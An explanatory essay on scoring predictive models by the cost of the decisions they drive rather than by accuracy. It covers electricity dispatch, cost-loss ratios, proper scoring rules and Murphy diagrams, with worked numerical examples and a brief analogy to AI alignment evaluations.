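# Evaluating predictive models by the cost of the decisions they drive

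## Forecasts, dispatch decisions and the two ways to score them

A predictive model uses data to estimate something not yet known, such as tomorrow's temperature or a patient's risk of a stroke. People usually judge a model by its accuracy, or how close its estimates are to what happens. Most people use estimates to make decisions, so they can also judge a model by what those decisions cost or save them. The two judgements often agree, but when they don't, the more accurate model is the worse one to use. Some of the most careful measurements of how they differ come from electricity supply, where people use forecasts to make decisions every day and most mistakes have a price.

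In *Cost-Oriented Load Forecasting*, Zhang, Wang and Hug (2021) simulated a year of running a small grid with six generators, three batteries and 21 points of demand, using next-day demand forecasts from several models. They trained one set of neural networks in the usual way, to keep squared errors small, and its forecasts missed actual demand by 5.36 percent on average. They trained another set on estimates of what each error would cost the grid, and its forecasts missed by 5.49 percent. Running the grid on the first set's forecasts cost on average 22.27 percent more than with perfect forecasts, compared with 19.21 percent more for the second set, even though the second set was slightly less accurate.

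| Model | What training reduced | Average error (%) | Average extra cost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Squared error | 5.77 | 24.04 |
| Linear regression | Estimated cost, hour by hour | 5.89 | 21.59 |
| Neural network | Squared error | 5.36 | 22.27 |
| Neural network | Estimated cost, hour by hour | 5.49 | 19.21 |

Two results suggest that the reversal was not luck, even though the difference in accuracy was only 0.13 percentage points. The cost-trained networks led to lower costs at every hour of the day. The cost-trained linear regression, a much simpler model, also led to lower costs than the accuracy-trained neural network, although its error was half a percentage point larger. Accuracy still mattered, since under either kind of training the neural network had both a smaller error and a smaller extra cost than the linear regression. But the average error doesn't distinguish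 forecasts that are too high from those that are too low. In this grid a shortage cost more than a surplus of the same size, and the cost-trained networks forecast too high slightly more often, in 54 percent of hours compared with 52 percent for the accuracy-trained networks.

### Scheduling a day ahead, balancing on the day

Dispatch means deciding how much each generator, battery and grid connection supplies in each period. Supply must match demand at every moment, but many power stations cannot start or change their output quickly, so operators work in two stages.

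The first stage takes place the day before. In most organised American markets, according to FERC, the federal energy regulator, a regional operator forecasts the next day's demand, power plant owners offer electricity for each hour, and the operator picks the cheapest mix that meets the forecast. The result is financially binding on the owners. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) model this stage mathematically in *Toward Value-oriented Renewable Energy Forecasting*, for an operator with wind power and slow-start generators. The operator sets the generators' output for each hour of the next day at the lowest cost, within limits on each generator's output and how much it can change from one hour to the next. Planned generation plus forecast wind must equal demand. Such a schedule is hard to revise later. A combined heat and power plant, for example, has to run largely when its heat customers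 need heat.

The second stage begins when actual demand, wind and sun depart from the forecast. American operators then update their instructions every few minutes. In Britain, the national operator buys adjustments through a continuous auction, which NESO's *What is the Balancing Mechanism?* describes as running in half-hour periods. If supply falls short, the operator can call on fast generators, discharge batteries or import power. When those run out, it has to cut off some customers, which is called load shedding. If there is too much supply, the operator can turn generators down, export power or discard renewable output, which is called curtailment. Curtailment is routine, and in the real-time market that links much of western North America it came to more than 5,200 gigawatt-hours of wind and solar output in a single year, according to California ISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market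 Issues and Performance* (2026).

The cost of a forecast error depends on what the operator can still do to correct for it. Saleptsis, Mussetta and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty*, model a small industrial grid in Milan whose operator commits the battery's charging plan a day ahead and cannot change it afterwards. On the day, the operator can adjust only the exchange with the main grid, curtailment and load shedding. If the demand forecast was too low, the operator buys extra power at the going tariff until imports reach their limit, then has to shed load to cover the rest of the shortfall, at a far higher penalty. The same error in megawatts can therefore cost much more at seven in the evening than at noon, and a few hours when imports are at their limit can account for most of the cost of a 24-hour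 schedule.

Overestimating demand also causes different problems from underestimating it. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026), which deals with forecasts for safety-critical grids, explains that a utility that expects too much demand commits generation it does not need and wastes fuel, but rarely endangers the system. If the utility expects too little, it may run short of power.

An operator could guard against some of this by planning for many possible outcomes, each with its probability, and choosing the schedule with the lowest expected cost over both stages. Zhang, Jia and colleagues also describe this method, which they call stochastic dispatch. It needs many scenarios and a lot of computing, and most central operators do something closer to scheduling from a single forecast. This makes the forecast influential, because it is the only way to account for anything the operator does not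 plan for in the schedule.

### Measuring the error

Two measures dominate the scoring of single-number forecasts. With ŷ for a forecast, y for the actual value and N for the number of forecasts, they are:

mean absolute error = (1/N) Σ |ŷ − y|

root mean squared error = √[(1/N) Σ (ŷ − y)²]

The mean absolute error is the average size of a miss. The percentages in the table above are a variant that divides each miss by the actual demand before averaging. The root mean squared error gives extra weight to large misses. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, calculates both for ten days of temperature forecasts in its guide *Forecast Verification*. The misses range from 1 to 6 degrees, with a mean absolute error of 2.8 degrees and a root mean squared error of 3.2 degrees. The single 6-degree miss accounts for about a fifth of the sum of the misses and more than a third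 of the sum of their squares.

Neither figure changes if every error switches sign, so a model that always forecasts 500 megawatts too low gets the same score as one that always forecasts 500 megawatts too high.

Other forecasts give a range of outcomes with probabilities, and the standard measure for these is the continuous ranked probability score. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, define it by comparing two cumulative distributions. The first gives the forecast probability that demand will be at or below a given level, say 30,000 megawatts. The second is 1 if demand did stay at or below that level and 0 if it did not. The score squares the difference between the two and adds up these squares over all possible levels. A narrow forecast centred on the right value scores close to zero, while a vague or misplaced one scores higher. For a forecast that consists of one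 number, the score equals the absolute error.

None of these formulas contains a price.

### Measuring the cost

To bring prices in, one has to follow the forecast through to the decision. Let z stand for a decision, here a schedule, and z(ŷ) for the schedule that the operator's software produces from the forecast ŷ. Normally that is the schedule that would be cheapest if ŷ came true. When the day is over and y is known, the operator can add up what the schedule cost, including all the balancing it made necessary. This total is the decision cost:

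decision cost = C(z(ŷ), y)

Some days are expensive however good the forecast was, so researchers often subtract the cost of the best schedule anyone could have chosen with perfect foresight. The difference is the regret:

regret = C(z(ŷ), y) − min over z of C(z, y)

*Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* (Xu and Teng, 2026) represents the process as a chain of functions. The forecast goes into the dispatch problem, which produces a schedule. A second problem then corrects that schedule using the actual y. C includes the cost of both the schedule and the correction.

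*Application-Driven Learning* (2021) gives a toy example in which demand in a certain hour will be either 0 or 2 megawatt-hours (MWh), with equal chances. Generation costs $10 per MWh, each MWh of unmet demand costs $100, and a surplus adds no further cost. The forecast with the smallest squared error is the average, 1 MWh, and it leads to a schedule of 1.1 MWh. If demand turns out to be 0, the operator has spent $11. If it turns out to be 2, the operator pays the same $11 plus $90 for the missing 0.9 MWh. The same prices determine the cost of scheduling 2 MWh every time, and the regrets.

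| Schedule | Cost if demand is 0 | Cost if demand is 2 | Average cost | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 MWh | $11 | $101 | $56 | $46 |
| 2 MWh | $20 | $20 | $20 | $10 |
| Perfect foresight | $0 | $20 | $10 | $0 |

Acting on a forecast of 2 MWh instead of 1 MWh cuts the average cost by almost two thirds, even though the 2 MWh forecast is no better by the usual measures. Both forecasts have a mean absolute error of 1 MWh, and the 2 MWh forecast has a larger root mean squared error, 1.41 MWh against 1 MWh.

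The example also shows that zero regret is not a realistic target. Even the better schedule has an average regret of $10, because nobody can prepare for both 0 and 2. On a real grid, a schedule may miss the minimum cost even when demand is known exactly. *How to predict and optimise with asymmetric error metrics* (2022) reports a gap of 5.2 percent between the lowest possible cost and the cost of the schedule its software produced from actual demand instead of a forecast.

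Decision cost and regret rank two models the same way if both are tested on the same days, because the ideal cost subtracted to get regret depends only on y. Averaging regret as a percentage can change that ranking. Zhang, Wang and Hug divide each hour's regret by that hour's ideal cost before averaging, so a dollar wasted in a cheap hour counts for more than a dollar wasted in an expensive one. Their figures of 22.27 and 19.21 percent are such averages and do not translate directly into a yearly bill. The ranking would probably be the same in dollars, since the cost-trained networks did better at every hour of the day.

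### Murphy's three kinds of goodness

Meteorologists had names for most of these ideas long before energy researchers took them up. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separates three things that people may mean by a good forecast. Consistency is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster believes. Quality is the match between the forecast and what happened, which the error measures above try to capture. Value is the benefit that decision makers gain by using the forecast rather than an alternative, such as planning on the long-run average. The simplest way to calculate value is the cost-loss model, in which a user weighs the cost of a precaution against the loss it would prevent.

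"Forecasts possess no intrinsic value," Murphy wrote in the same essay; they acquire it by influencing what their users decide. CAWCR's guide gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is of high quality but almost no value because everyone expects clear skies there. In the guide's opposite example, a model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but in the wrong spots does badly on most standard measures, but may still be very useful to a forecaster who has to warn the public.

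Murphy reported that forecast quality and value have a nonlinear relationship. It may also fail to be monotonic, meaning that value can fall as quality rises, unless the assessment accounts for the many attributes of quality. He counted nine, including bias, the gap between the average forecast and the average outcome. The neural networks in the opening case differed in both the size and the direction of their errors, and a score that measures only size misses the difference in direction, which mattered to the grid.

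Operators sometimes deliberately give up consistency to gain value. In 2025 California's operators raised the demand forecasts used in their 15-minute market by about 1,400 megawatts on average in the hour before 7 p.m., roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. California ISO gives two reasons for such adjustments: they make up for inaccuracies in the models, and they create spare capacity that can ramp up quickly. Only the second departs from the operators' best estimate of demand. It probably explains a good part of the total, because the average adjustment in the 5-minute market for the same hour was only 430 megawatts, and a plain correction of the estimate should be about the same size in both markets. The practice also contributes to higher prices in the 15-minute market, and the organisation's market monitors describe California's use of it as an outlier in the region.

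### The same question for AI systems

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves as its developers and users intend. Typically, testers give a language model a set of questions or tasks, and a person or another model grades each response. This grade is an output score, roughly comparable to mean absolute error in forecasting, because it rates the response itself and the testers do not observe what follows from it. Yet people act on responses much as operators act on forecasts. A patient may change a dose, or a company may run code the model wrote, and some mistakes do no harm while others do a great deal. Zhang, Wang and Hug asked whether the neural network with the better score also led to better results, and the same question applies to language models. It is harder to answer for them because engineers can write down C for a power grid and work out afterwards what the best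 schedule would have been, whereas there is no agreed way to measure the consequences of a chatbot's advice, and the people who follow that advice seldom report back.

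## What a forecast is worth to one user and to many

A grid operator has to settle hundreds of connected quantities every day, which makes it hard to see where the value of a forecast comes from. The cost-loss model reduces the problem to one choice: take a precaution or do without. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces it back to the early twentieth century. The precaution costs C whatever the weather does next. If the user goes without and the bad event happens, the user loses L. If the user goes without and nothing happens, there is nothing to pay. (C is a single price here, not the cost function of the previous section.)

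Suppose the forecast gives the event a probability p, and that events with this forecast probability really do happen that often. The precaution costs C for certain. Going without costs L with probability p, or pL on average. The precaution is therefore the cheaper choice when pL is greater than C, which gives the rule:

act if p > C/L

The fraction C/L is the user's cost-loss ratio. If gritting the roads costs a council one eighth of what an icy night on untreated roads would cost, the council should grit whenever the chance of ice is above 12.5 percent, even though most nights with a chance just above that will have no ice. Richardson shows that the rule also holds under looser assumptions. When a precaution prevents only part of the loss, L becomes the part it prevents. Users who care about avoiding a large loss, and not only about their average expense, should act at a lower probability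 than C/L.

### Relative economic value

Someone who has no forecast and knows only how often the event happens, a frequency o, can either always take the precaution, at a cost of C each time, or never take it, at an average cost of oL. The cheaper of the two is the baseline. With perfect foresight, the user would take the precaution only when the event was coming, at an average cost of oC. Relative economic value measures how far the forecast moves the user from the baseline towards perfect foresight:

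V = (baseline expense − expense with the forecast) / (baseline expense − expense with perfect foresight)

A value of 0 means the forecast saves nothing compared with the baseline, and 1 means it saves as much as a perfect forecast would. A negative value means the user would do better to ignore the forecast.

For a forecast that only says yes or no, two figures describe its performance. The hit rate H is the share of events that the forecast predicted. The false alarm rate F is the share of non-events for which it wrongly predicted an event. With a for the cost-loss ratio, the formula becomes:

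V = [min(a, o) − F·a·(1 − o) + H·o·(1 − a) − o] / [min(a, o) − o·a]

If ice forms on 20 nights out of 100, and the forecast predicts it on 16 of those nights and on 8 of the other 80, then o is 0.2, H is 0.8 and F is 0.1. Gritting costs $1,000 a night, and an icy night on untreated roads costs $8,000. A council that follows the forecast grits on 24 nights and misses the ice on 4, for a total of $56,000. Gritting every night would cost $100,000 and never gritting would cost $160,000, so the baseline is $100,000. Perfect foresight would cost $20,000. The forecast saves $44,000 out of a possible $80,000, so its value is 0.55.

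Other users of the same forecast do better or worse. Each user in the table can take a precaution that costs $1,000, but each faces a different potential loss.

| Cost-loss ratio | Loss per event | Baseline | With the forecast | Perfect foresight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | $25,000 | $100,000 | $124,000 | $20,000 | −0.30 |
| 0.125 | $8,000 | $100,000 | $56,000 | $20,000 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | $5,000 | $100,000 | $44,000 | $20,000 | 0.70 |
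| 0.5 | $2,000 | $40,000 | $32,000 | $20,000 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | $1,250 | $25,000 | $29,000 | $20,000 | −0.80 |

A forecast's value is highest, at H − F, for a user whose cost-loss ratio equals the frequency of the event. Users with a ratio below about 0.05 do better to take the precaution every night, because the four missed nights cost them so much. Users with a ratio above about 0.67 do better never to take it, because of the false alarms. Richardson found the same pattern in real five-day forecasts of rain. Users with a ratio near 0.3 got about 40 percent of the value of perfect forecasts, and users below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none.

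A probability forecast is useful to more people than a single forecast because each person can choose the probability at which to act. Weather services usually estimate that probability by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions, and counting how many predict the event. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares a single forecast with an ensemble for unusually warm temperatures one day ahead. The single forecast had positive value for cost-loss ratios from 0.06 to 0.56, and the ensemble for ratios from 0.01 to 0.71. For the user who gained most, the value was about 0.7 with the ensemble and 0.47 with the single forecast.

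Some published values are a little high. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which presents a system for predicting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, tries every available probability threshold for each cost-loss ratio and reports the best result. A real user has to choose the threshold beforehand. If the forecast probabilities are too high or too low, a user who acts when the probability reaches C/L will get less value than reported.

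### From one user to all users

Because a forecast's value differs so much between users, a weather service that wants a single figure for it has to average across them. Murphy showed in 1966 that a common accuracy score already does this.

Suppose every user has the same loss, L = 1, so that a user's precaution costs a = C/L, and that users' ratios a cover the whole range from 0 to 1. When the forecast probability is p, users with a below p take the precaution and those with a above p do not.

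If the event happens, perfect foresight would have cost a, the price of the precaution. Users who took it have no regret. Users who did not have lost 1 instead of a, so their regret is 1 − a. These are the users with ratios from p to 1, and their regrets add up to:

∫ from p to 1 of (1 − a) da = (1 − p)²/2

If the event does not happen, perfect foresight would have cost nothing. Users who went without the precaution have no regret. Users who took it have wasted a, and they are the ones with ratios from 0 to p:

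∫ from 0 to p of a da = p²/2

Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Both results equal (p − y)²/2, so a forecast of 0.7 gives an average regret of 0.045 if the event happens and 0.245 if it doesn't. The average of (p − y)² over many forecasts is the Brier score, one of the oldest accuracy measures for probability forecasts. The average regret of users with evenly spread cost-loss ratios is therefore half the Brier score.

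The Brier score contains no price because the integration averages over all prices. The result also holds for savings. Palmer and Richardson use the Brier skill score, which is a forecast's improvement over always predicting the long-run frequency, as a share of the greatest possible improvement. If users are spread evenly across prices, their combined savings are the same share of what perfect foresight would save them.

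The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a score for probability forecasts that is best in expectation when forecasters report what they truly believe. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) explains that every such rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of the regrets above, and that the rules differ only in how much weight they give each cost-loss ratio. The Brier score weights all ratios equally. The logarithmic score, which developers often use to train models, gives a ratio of 0.01 about 25 times the weight of a ratio of 0.5.

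In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show that accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right, amounts to the regret of a single user with a ratio of 0.5, for whom a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. At two of the three, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy, while fewer than 15 percent used a proper scoring rule.

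Murphy's result extends to forecasts of quantities through the continuous ranked probability score. At any level of demand, say 30,000 megawatts, the squared difference used in this score is the Brier score for the event "demand stays at or below this level". Adding up these Brier scores over all levels gives twice the total regret of users whose cost-loss ratios and levels of interest are both evenly spread. The mean absolute error is the same score applied to single-number forecasts, so it can also be read as the regret of many users who all treat the number as certain.

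Palmer and Richardson use this to calculate that if perfect forecasts would save the European economy €100 billion, a forecasting system with a skill of 0.2 on the continuous ranked probability score would save €20 billion. The calculation depends on users being evenly spread and having equal amounts to lose, and neither is likely.

### Real users are not evenly spread

The cost-loss ratios estimated for real decisions are mostly low. Richardson lists 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for carrying extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads. None of these exceeds one eighth, whereas the Brier score gives equal weight to all ratios from 0 to 1. The list is short, but low ratios make economic sense because a precaution that costs nearly as much as the loss it prevents is seldom worth taking.

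Richardson also shows that the Brier skill score can greatly understate what a forecast is worth to some users. In forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on about 2 percent of occasions, the score was only 0.06, but the user who gained most got about 60 percent of the value of perfect forecasts. The score was so low because it gave a lot of weight to users with high cost-loss ratios, who gained almost nothing and may be very rare in practice.

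The choice of score can also change which forecast ranks higher, as Flores and colleagues found with models that predict breast cancer. If a score only understated the value of every forecast by the same proportion, people could still use it to choose between them. Doctors recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen when a patient's risk is above a threshold, but they disagree on whether the threshold should be 1.66, 2 or 3 percent. A standard model had a Brier score of 0.0263, and a version modified to concentrate on the 2 percent threshold had a much worse 0.0415. When the researchers averaged regret only over thresholds from 1.66 to 3 percent, the modified model did better, with 0.000545 against 0.000662. Its bad predictions mattered at high thresholds, which no doctor would use for this drug. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers moved the ends of the range moderately.

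Two forecasts with similar accuracy can also suit different people. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared an AI weather model with the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre, ECMWF. The two had similar continuous ranked probability scores for temperature 15 days ahead. In simulations of growers deciding whether to protect their plants from frost, relying on the AI model cost up to 15 percent less for hardy plants, which die only in severe cold, but up to 11 percent more for sensitive ones. The researchers had to invent the growers' costs, though, and they checked each model against a different record of the actual weather, which may explain part of the gap. In another task, where wind farms promise an amount of power in advance, the two models led to nearly the same costs. Raeth and Ludwig suspect this is because the wind farms' decision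 depends on the whole range of possible wind speeds, much as the accuracy score does.

### When accuracy rises and value falls

Murphy observed at least as early as 1987, in a paper with Ehrendorfer, that a forecast's value can fall as its quality rises. Doswell and Brooks (1998), in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, illustrate this with a forecaster who raises the hit rate simply by predicting the event more often.

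In the ice example, suppose the forecaster predicts ice on 18 of the 20 icy nights and on 24 of the other 80. The hit rate rises from 0.8 to 0.9, but the extra false alarms reduce the forecast's value from 0.40 to −0.30 for the user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.5. For the user with a ratio of 0.04, the value rises from −0.30 to 0.10. The value to the council barely changes.

A better Brier score can also lead to worse decisions, so the problem is not limited to the hit rate, which is arguably a poor measure of accuracy because it ignores false alarms. *Probability Contracts* (2026) examines language models that give different probabilities, p and p′, for the same event depending on how a user asks. Averaging the two always gives a better expected Brier score than picking one at random, by (p − p′)²/4. Suppose the model's answers are 0.1 and 0.4, the true probability is 0.15, and the user's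 cost-loss ratio is 0.2, so the user should not act. The average, 0.25, leads the user to act every time, at a cost of 0.2. Picking at random leads the user to act half the time, at an average cost of 0.175. In the paper's tests, averaging led to higher losses in 3 of 20 combinations of model and cost.

The link between accuracy and value is weaker still when a decision involves more than two possible outcomes. *On the Nature of the Nonexistence of Ordinal Relationships* (1977) considers a fruit grower who faces three possible levels of cold and has three possible actions, and finds that a more accurate forecast can be worth less in this case too.

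### When one forecast is better for everyone

Users with different cost-loss ratios sometimes agree on which forecast is better. To check this, Ehm and colleagues plot each forecast's average regret against the cost-loss ratio in a Murphy diagram. If the first forecast's curve is never above the second's, no user who takes the forecasts at face value would do better with the second. If the curves cross, some users should prefer one forecast and some the other. The area under each curve is half the Brier score, so comparing Brier scores compares only the areas and doesn't show whether the curves cross.

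NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* compares an ensemble with a single, more detailed forecast from the American weather service. One day ahead, the ensemble was worth more to most users, but not to those with cost-loss ratios between 0.2 and 0.5. From three days ahead, it was worth more to all users.

A Murphy diagram evaluates forecasts as issued, but an experienced user can learn to correct them. Doswell and Brooks imagine a forecaster who is always wrong, predicting rain on every dry day and sunshine on every wet one. The forecaster would do terribly on any accuracy score, yet a user who did the opposite of what each forecast suggested would always be prepared for the weather. For users like this, a forecast's value depends on how much information it contains.

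Statisticians compare information by sufficiency, also known as Blackwell dominance. Ehrendorfer and Murphy (1988) apply it to weather forecasts. System A is sufficient for system B if someone could produce B's forecasts by adding random noise to A's. Suppose A forecasts a probability of 90 percent half the time and 10 percent the other half, and the event happens at those rates. If A's forecast is flipped at random a quarter of the time, the event happens after 70 percent of the resulting high forecasts and 30 percent of the low ones. A system B that forecasts 70 and 30 percent in this pattern therefore adds nothing to A.

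Every informed user can therefore do at least as well with A as with B. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, explains sufficiency as the ability to imitate, in that a forecaster who has A can add the noise and produce forecasts with the same statistical properties as B's. A user with A can thus achieve anything possible with B, and can usually do better by leaving out the noise. In the example, a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.5 and a loss of 1 pays 0.3 on average with A and 0.4 with B. A user with a ratio of 0.05 takes the precaution every time with either system, so gains nothing from using A instead of B.

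Often neither system is sufficient for the other, for example when each uses data that the other lacks. Ehrendorfer and Murphy found that a smaller mean squared error is generally not enough to show that one system is sufficient for the other, unless its accuracy is above some fairly high level. Bröcker adds that when neither is sufficient, the ranking probably depends on the choice of scoring rule.

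### The case for accuracy

The best argument for judging forecasts by accuracy is that a fully accurate probability forecast serves every user at once. Suppose the forecast is the true conditional distribution, which gives the correct probability of every outcome given x, the information available to the forecaster. A user with any cost function can work out the expected cost of each possible decision and choose the lowest. Because the distribution is correct, these expected costs are also the decisions' true average costs. A different forecast can't lead the user to a decision with a lower expected cost, because the user still chooses from the same list. This is true for every x, so it is true overall, and the forecaster never needs to know the user's costs.

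This matters a great deal to a weather service, whose forecasts go to orchards, airlines and councils, and also to a single user whose costs may change. The modified breast cancer model was best for today's tamoxifen thresholds, but it would be a bad choice for a treatment justified only at a much higher risk. A strictly proper scoring rule gives its best expected score only to the true distribution, which is the forecast that suits every user, so forecasters who keep improving such a score are at least moving toward that forecast.

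Ehm and colleagues point out that real forecasts are hardly ever ideal in this sense, and Raeth and Ludwig add that it is difficult even to verify whether a forecast is ideal. Two imperfect forecasts can be wrong in different places, and which errors cost more then depends on the user. A misspecified model, whose family of possible predictions does not contain the true relationship, will be wrong somewhere however much data it has.

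The argument also assumes that people use the forecast optimally. *What is the true value of forecasts?* (2009) replaces the perfectly rational user of the cost-loss model with one who learns from experience whether to trust the forecast. These users get less value than the standard model predicts, and the shortfall is greatest for users with moderate cost-loss ratios and for forecasts of moderate skill.

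A user who receives only a single number may still be unable to make the best decision, even if the number is as accurate as it can be. In the previous section's toy grid, demand was either 0 or 2 megawatt-hours with equal chances. The mean was 1, but the cheapest schedule on average was 2. If demand in another hour is certain to be 1, the mean and the cheapest schedule are both 1. An operator who is told only the mean cannot tell the two hours apart, so no rule for turning that number into a schedule can be best in both.

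A forecaster could send a more useful number, but it would have to differ for each user. If generating a megawatt-hour costs $10 and each missing one costs $100, the cheapest schedule is the level that demand has a 90 percent chance of not exceeding. If each missing one costs only $20, the cheapest schedule is the median of demand. The mean is enough for some decisions. Ehm and colleagues describe an investor who can pay a fixed price for an uncertain revenue. Taxes aside, the investor should pay whenever the mean revenue is higher than the price. The mean is enough here because each extra dollar of revenue is worth the same to the investor, whereas a shortage on a grid costs more than a surplus of the same size.

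## Why errors in a few critical hours can outweigh average accuracy

On most grids, an error in the demand forecast costs little in most hours but a lot in a few. In an invented example day, each megawatt-hour of error costs €10 in 22 of the 24 hours, whether the forecast was too high or too low. In the other two hours, both in the evening, forecasting too high still costs €10 per MWh, but forecasting too low costs €1,000 per MWh. Forecast A is off by 10 MW in each ordinary hour and is 25 MW too low in both evening hours. Forecast B is off by 12.5 MW in each ordinary hour and is 5 MW too high in both evening hours.

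| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 11.25 MW | 11.88 MW |
| Root mean squared error | 11.99 MW | 12.05 MW |
| Cost of the 22 ordinary hours | €2,200 | €2,750 |
| Cost of the two evening hours | €50,000 | €100 |
| Total cost | €52,200 | €2,850 |

Forecast A is better on both accuracy measures but costs 18 times as much. The two evening hours account for 19 percent of its total error but 96 percent of its cost. Root mean squared error gives extra weight to the 25 MW misses only because they are large, although their price affects the cost far more than their size does.

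If A had been 25 MW too high in the evening instead of too low, both accuracy measures would have been the same, but A's cost would have been €2,700, slightly less than B's. B is cheaper whenever an evening shortfall costs more than €13 per MWh, so the result doesn't depend on an extreme price.

The example simply assumes that some errors are expensive. On real grids, at least four mechanisms make them so.

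### Shortfalls cost more than surpluses

Suppose each missing megawatt-hour costs u and each surplus one costs o. An operator has scheduled q megawatt-hours and is considering one more. Let F(q) be the probability that demand turns out to be q or less. If demand is higher than q, which has probability 1 − F(q), the extra unit saves u. If not, it goes to waste and costs o. It is worth adding as long as

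(1 − F(q)) · u > F(q) · o

As q rises, the left side shrinks and the right side grows. The cheapest schedule q* is where they are equal, which gives:

F(q*) = u / (u + o)

Economists call this the newsvendor quantile, after a newspaper seller who must buy copies before knowing how many customers will come. It is the cost-loss rule applied to one megawatt-hour at a time, because each extra unit is a precaution worth taking if the chance of needing it is above o/(u + o).

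In the ordinary hours of the example, u and o are equal, so the operator should schedule the median of demand. In the evening hours the formula gives 1,000/1,010, or about 0.99, so the operator should schedule a level that demand has a 1 percent chance of exceeding. If demand in those hours follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 MW, that level is 23 MW above the median. Scheduling it costs about €270 an hour on average, compared with about €4,000 for scheduling the median.

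In practice, u is hard to know. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* estimates the two costs from California's market prices and finds that yearly averages can put the quantile below 0.5, as if surpluses were the bigger problem. The researchers conclude that market prices leave out part of the cost of an unreliable supply. They multiply the ratio of u to o by a premium that the operator chooses, so the quantile depends partly on a policy decision about how much reliability is worth.

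### Costs jump when a limit binds

In the newsvendor formula, every missing megawatt-hour costs the same, but operators use their cheapest remedies first. Suppose an operator can import up to 20 MW extra at €50 per MWh and must shed load beyond that, at €1,000 per MWh. Being 10 MW short for three hours costs €1,500. Being 30 MW short for one hour and exactly right for the other two costs €11,000, although the mean absolute error is 10 MW in both cases.

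Squaring the errors would help in this case, but not in general. A 10 MW shortfall costs €10,000 if the operator is already importing as much as the line can carry, while a 20 MW shortfall costs €1,000 if the line has 20 MW to spare. The cost of an error depends on how close the grid is to its limits at that moment.

Xu and Teng use a standard test network with 118 nodes. Correcting a single day's schedule on it involves more than 24,000 limits, including the capacity of each generator and transmission line. Which limits bind depends on the weather and on demand elsewhere in the network. They argue that, for this reason, no simple formula can adequately translate forecast errors into costs.

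### A battery carries a mistake into later hours

Suppose an operator plans to charge a battery with 20 MWh of spare power at 3 p.m. and use it at 7 p.m. Demand at 3 p.m. turns out to be 20 MW higher than forecast, so there is no spare power, and none becomes available later in the afternoon. Demand at 7 p.m. matches the forecast, but the battery is empty and the grid is 20 MWh short. At €1,000 per MWh, the shortage costs €20,000. An hour-by-hour comparison of forecast and actual demand would show a 20 MW error at 3 p.m., when errors seem to cost €10 per MWh, and no error at 7 p.m.

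The price of a battery's energy at 3 p.m. should therefore include what that energy could be worth in the evening. California ISO's market monitors recommend rules that encourage battery owners to include this later value in their offers during the hours before the evening peak. The state's main grid had 16.8 gigawatts of battery capacity by mid-2026, more than a third of its highest demand in 2025.

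Batteries can also reduce the cost of errors. An operator who can change the charging plan during the day can store an unexpected surplus and use it to cover a later shortfall. How much a battery helps depends on how much energy it holds when the error occurs, which depends on how it was charged and discharged in all the earlier hours.

### Ramp limits make timing matter

Most large power stations can change their output only gradually. In the next example, the generators can add at most 100 MW per hour. The forecast predicts the right peak but puts the evening rise an hour too late.

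| Time | Demand (MW) | Forecast (MW) | Generation (MW) | Shortfall (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 p.m. | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 5 p.m. | 600 | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| 6 p.m. | 700 | 600 | 600 | 100 |
| 7 p.m. | 700 | 700 | 700 | 0 |

By 5 p.m. the operator can see that demand is above the forecast, but can only raise generation to 600 MW by 6 p.m., so the second hour is short as well. If demand had stayed at 600 MW and the forecast at 500 MW, the two errors would have been the same, but the generators would have caught up by 6 p.m. and only one hour would have been short. An error therefore tends to cost more when demand is climbing quickly. Demand on California's grid climbs this way every sunny evening, when rooftop solar output fades and homes start to draw power from the grid again.

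### Measuring error during a blackout

The most expensive hours can also be the hardest to score. In February 2021 a severe winter storm hit Texas, where ERCOT operates most of the grid. ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview (February 2021)* gives the average percentage error of its demand forecasts for that month. For forecasts made three hours, six hours and a day ahead, the error is below 3 percent only without 15–19 February, the days the overview lists as having load shedding.

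Failures of generating units drove the blackout, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), the report of a joint inquiry by the federal regulator FERC and the grid reliability body NERC. A perfect demand forecast would not have kept those units running. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 MW of ERCOT's generation was out of service, equal to nearly half of its record winter demand. At the worst point the operator had to cut off 20,000 MW of demand. Across Texas and neighbouring regions, freezing caused 44 percent of the failures, and fuel problems, mostly a lack of natural gas, caused another 31 percent. The power cuts made matters somewhat worse because they hit some of the facilities that produced gas for the power stations.

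ERCOT's overview gives no reason for excluding the five days, but a good reason is that while an operator is shedding load, the meters record the power customers receive, not the power they want. Suppose customers want 70,000 MW, as forecast, and the operator cuts off 20,000 MW. The recorded load is 50,000 MW, so a perfect forecast appears to be 40 percent too high. A forecast of 50,000 MW would get a perfect score despite being 20,000 MW below what customers wanted.

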